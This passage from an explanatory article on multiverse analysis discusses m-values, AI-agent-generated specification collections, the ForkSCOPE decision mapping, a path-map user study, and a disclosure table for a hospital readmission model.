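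In the hospital's table, one of eight specifications gives a lead of at least 4 points, so m = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. This is the lowest m-value that a result from eight specifications can have, so the hospital needs more specifications to tell whether its result is unusual. Suppose it has AI agents produce 200 acceptable comparisons, and four of those comparisons give Model 3 a lead of at least 4 points. Then m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. The standard error is about 0.02 if the comparisons are independent, and larger if all four came from the same agent.

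Miao and colleagues build the collection with a procedure called *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes descriptions of researchers, some who favour one answer, some who favour the other, and some with no stated belief. Several agents work from each description, and the software logs every specification they fit, including those they don't report. An AI reviewer then discards the flawed specifications. For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000 specifications for about $100, and 4,392 passed review.

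Of these specifications, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single specification. A reader who saw only one specification's confidence interval would therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 estimates by the human teams. If the teams' estimates had been typical of the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant estimates, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues call this consistent with substantial selective reporting. One would also expect this pattern if people and agents simply analyse data differently, and about 20% of the human estimates used types of model that the agents never tried. The 42 teams reported about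 21 estimates each, so they weren't each reporting a single chosen estimate.

### Whose set of analyses?

An m-value depends on which comparisons are included. Suppose only 40 of the hospital's 200 comparisons use a list of 100 patients, and these 40 include all four with a lead of at least 4 points. If the nurses can call only 100 patients, the other 160 comparisons are irrelevant to the hospital. Without them, m = 2 × 4/40 = 0.20, and the reported lead no longer looks unusual.

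A developer with a suspicious result could abuse the same freedom by declaring the inconvenient comparisons irrelevant, and a critic could do so by adding odd ones until a sound result looked extreme. Adding weak specifications also makes the spread of results look wider than it is. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning that a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole" if its makers never justify its alternatives.

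*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used AI agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers, addresses part of this problem. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed the data were not allowed to check how the treatment related to any outcome. An agent then fixed the list of alternative specifications before any agent estimated one, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper it was working on. This prevents the agents from choosing specifications for their results, but an agent can still misjudge which ones are reasonable.

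Agents may also sample the reasonable analyses unevenly. Miao and colleagues told theirs to vary seven kinds of choice, which gave the agents less reason to vary others. Every specification counts equally in the collection, whether the agent considered it the best available or tried it only to complete a round. Rebuilding the collection with another company's model changed whether m was below 0.05 for 7% of the human estimates. This overall agreement is reassuring, but if both collections flagged 13.5% of the estimates, each would have missed about a quarter of those the other flagged. Two AI models may also share habits that human experts lack.

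In the pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents disagreed about as much as human teams do, which is some evidence that agents don't all converge on one method. The paper proposes *agentic multiverse analysis*, in which agents list every defensible choice and run them all, instead of each exploring freely. This should cover the known choices more evenly, though free exploration may turn up choices that nobody thought to list.

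The most serious objection is that an unusual analysis may be the best one. Suppose only one of the hospital's 200 comparisons excludes patients who came back for planned chemotherapy, and it gives the lowest result. Its m-value is 0.01, yet it is the only comparison that measures what the nurses can change. Something similar may have happened in the immigration study. Other researchers reviewed each team's design without seeing its results, and rated moderate teams higher than teams with strong views in either direction. Borjas and Breznau point out that the conventional designs may still be further from the truth.

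A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analysts departed from common practice. A good answer would be that planned returns should not count. A high m-value proves little if all the agents share a mistake. No one should choose a specification for its m-value, since that would reward analysts for doing whatever most agents do.

### Charting what agents decided

Even when every specification is on record, nobody can read through thousands of scripts. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, a system that extracts the decisions from the code and groups them into forks. A language model assigns two actions to the same fork if a competent analyst could not do both in one script, since they are then alternative answers to the same question. Otherwise, it treats them as separate decisions.

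Balaji and colleagues found 317 forks in 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones from the study of soccer referees. Most came up in only a few analyses. To find the important ones, they looked for forks that came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and on which the analyses were substantially split. They measured a split by the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses choosing each option. An even split between two options scores 2, and a 90–10 split scores about 1.2. Only 17 forks came up in enough analyses and scored above 1.5.

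From the written reports alone, without the code, the system could recover only about 64% of the decisions in AI analyses and 53% of those in human ones. Lists of choices drawn up in advance also had gaps. A codebook that other researchers had used for the same AI analyses had no counterpart for 60% of the most common decision points.

The map depends partly on judgement. Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, though the common ones were stable. The 17 main forks predicted moderately well whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but hardly predicted the size of its estimate. Balaji and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users.

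The viewer shows which forks affect results most but hides the direction in which each option pushes the result, a design choice that would suit the hospital. Readers can then choose the option they find most defensible at each fork without steering toward an answer they like.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the alternatives changes what people believe. They asked 48 people with some statistical training about two questions, one on extramarital affairs and one on fights between groups of monkeys. Each person saw a single AI analysis for one question and either three or nine analyses, laid out as a specification curve, for the other. The single analysis was always the highest or lowest of the nine.

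The researchers measured how far people moved toward an extreme result, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Showing several analyses reduced this movement by about 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41 under the paper's statistical model. People also finished closer to the median of the nine analyses, but they spent more than two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. Few people had thought of alternatives by themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the model or its variables.

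The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so the benefit of showing more analyses would probably have been smaller if an agent had picked a typical one. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to help slightly more, but the study was too small to be sure. The three were the lowest, the median and the highest, and a developer free to pick any three could mislead people again. People who see several analyses can also still select among them, as one participant did by choosing the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

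### What to disclose

A hospital that publishes its choice can put most of what readers need into one short table and make the full log available to anyone who wants to check. It doesn't need a viewer or 200 extra comparisons. The figures here are invented.

| What to disclose | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Ten models, none abandoned. The analysts had seen two earlier models before they wrote the plan. |
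| Rule of choice | The highest share of returning patients caught, with models within two points treated as tied and lots drawn. Registered before training. |
| Judges | Two doctors, a nurse, a pharmacist and a manager. They saw feature lists and twenty cases, but no scores. |
| Spread of performance | The ten models caught 32% to 36% of returning patients on the validation data. The chosen model caught 35%. |
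| Spread of explanations | Medications are among the top five features in six of the ten models, including the chosen one. |
| Rejected options | One model fell below the 33% minimum. The judges rejected another because it used ward names, which will change in spring. Six of the other eight tied, and the lot decided. |
| Changes to the plan | None. |
| Fresh test | The chosen model caught 34% of returning patients among the next 3,000 discharges. |

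The number of candidates is the easiest detail to leave out of a report and one of the most useful. Readers of the Arena leaderboard, for example, can't tell whether a score comes from the only version a developer tested or the best of 27. But the count means little if they are nearly identical, so overseers should also describe how the candidates differ.

The row on explanations shows that four models do about as well without ranking medications near the top. If the hospital publishes an explanation of a single prediction, it should also name the methods and settings it tried, and say whether any of them changed the order of the features or the direction of their effects.

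Reports of experiments with language models need to count each kind of choice separately because, as Vaccaro points out, the choices multiply. A team that tried five prompts, four models, three sampling settings and two rules for repeating failed requests had 120 possible versions of its experiment, even if it ran only a few.

The spread should appear beside the main result, since people in the Path Maps study rarely thought of alternatives they couldn't see. The hospital could print the lowest, median and highest figures next to the chosen model's 35%. It should set that format in its plan so nobody can pick the most flattering comparison later.

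A team that trained 300 models can still report only ten, and the table will look complete. Software that logs every model automatically makes this harder if someone outside the team keeps the log and the team can't easily train models elsewhere.
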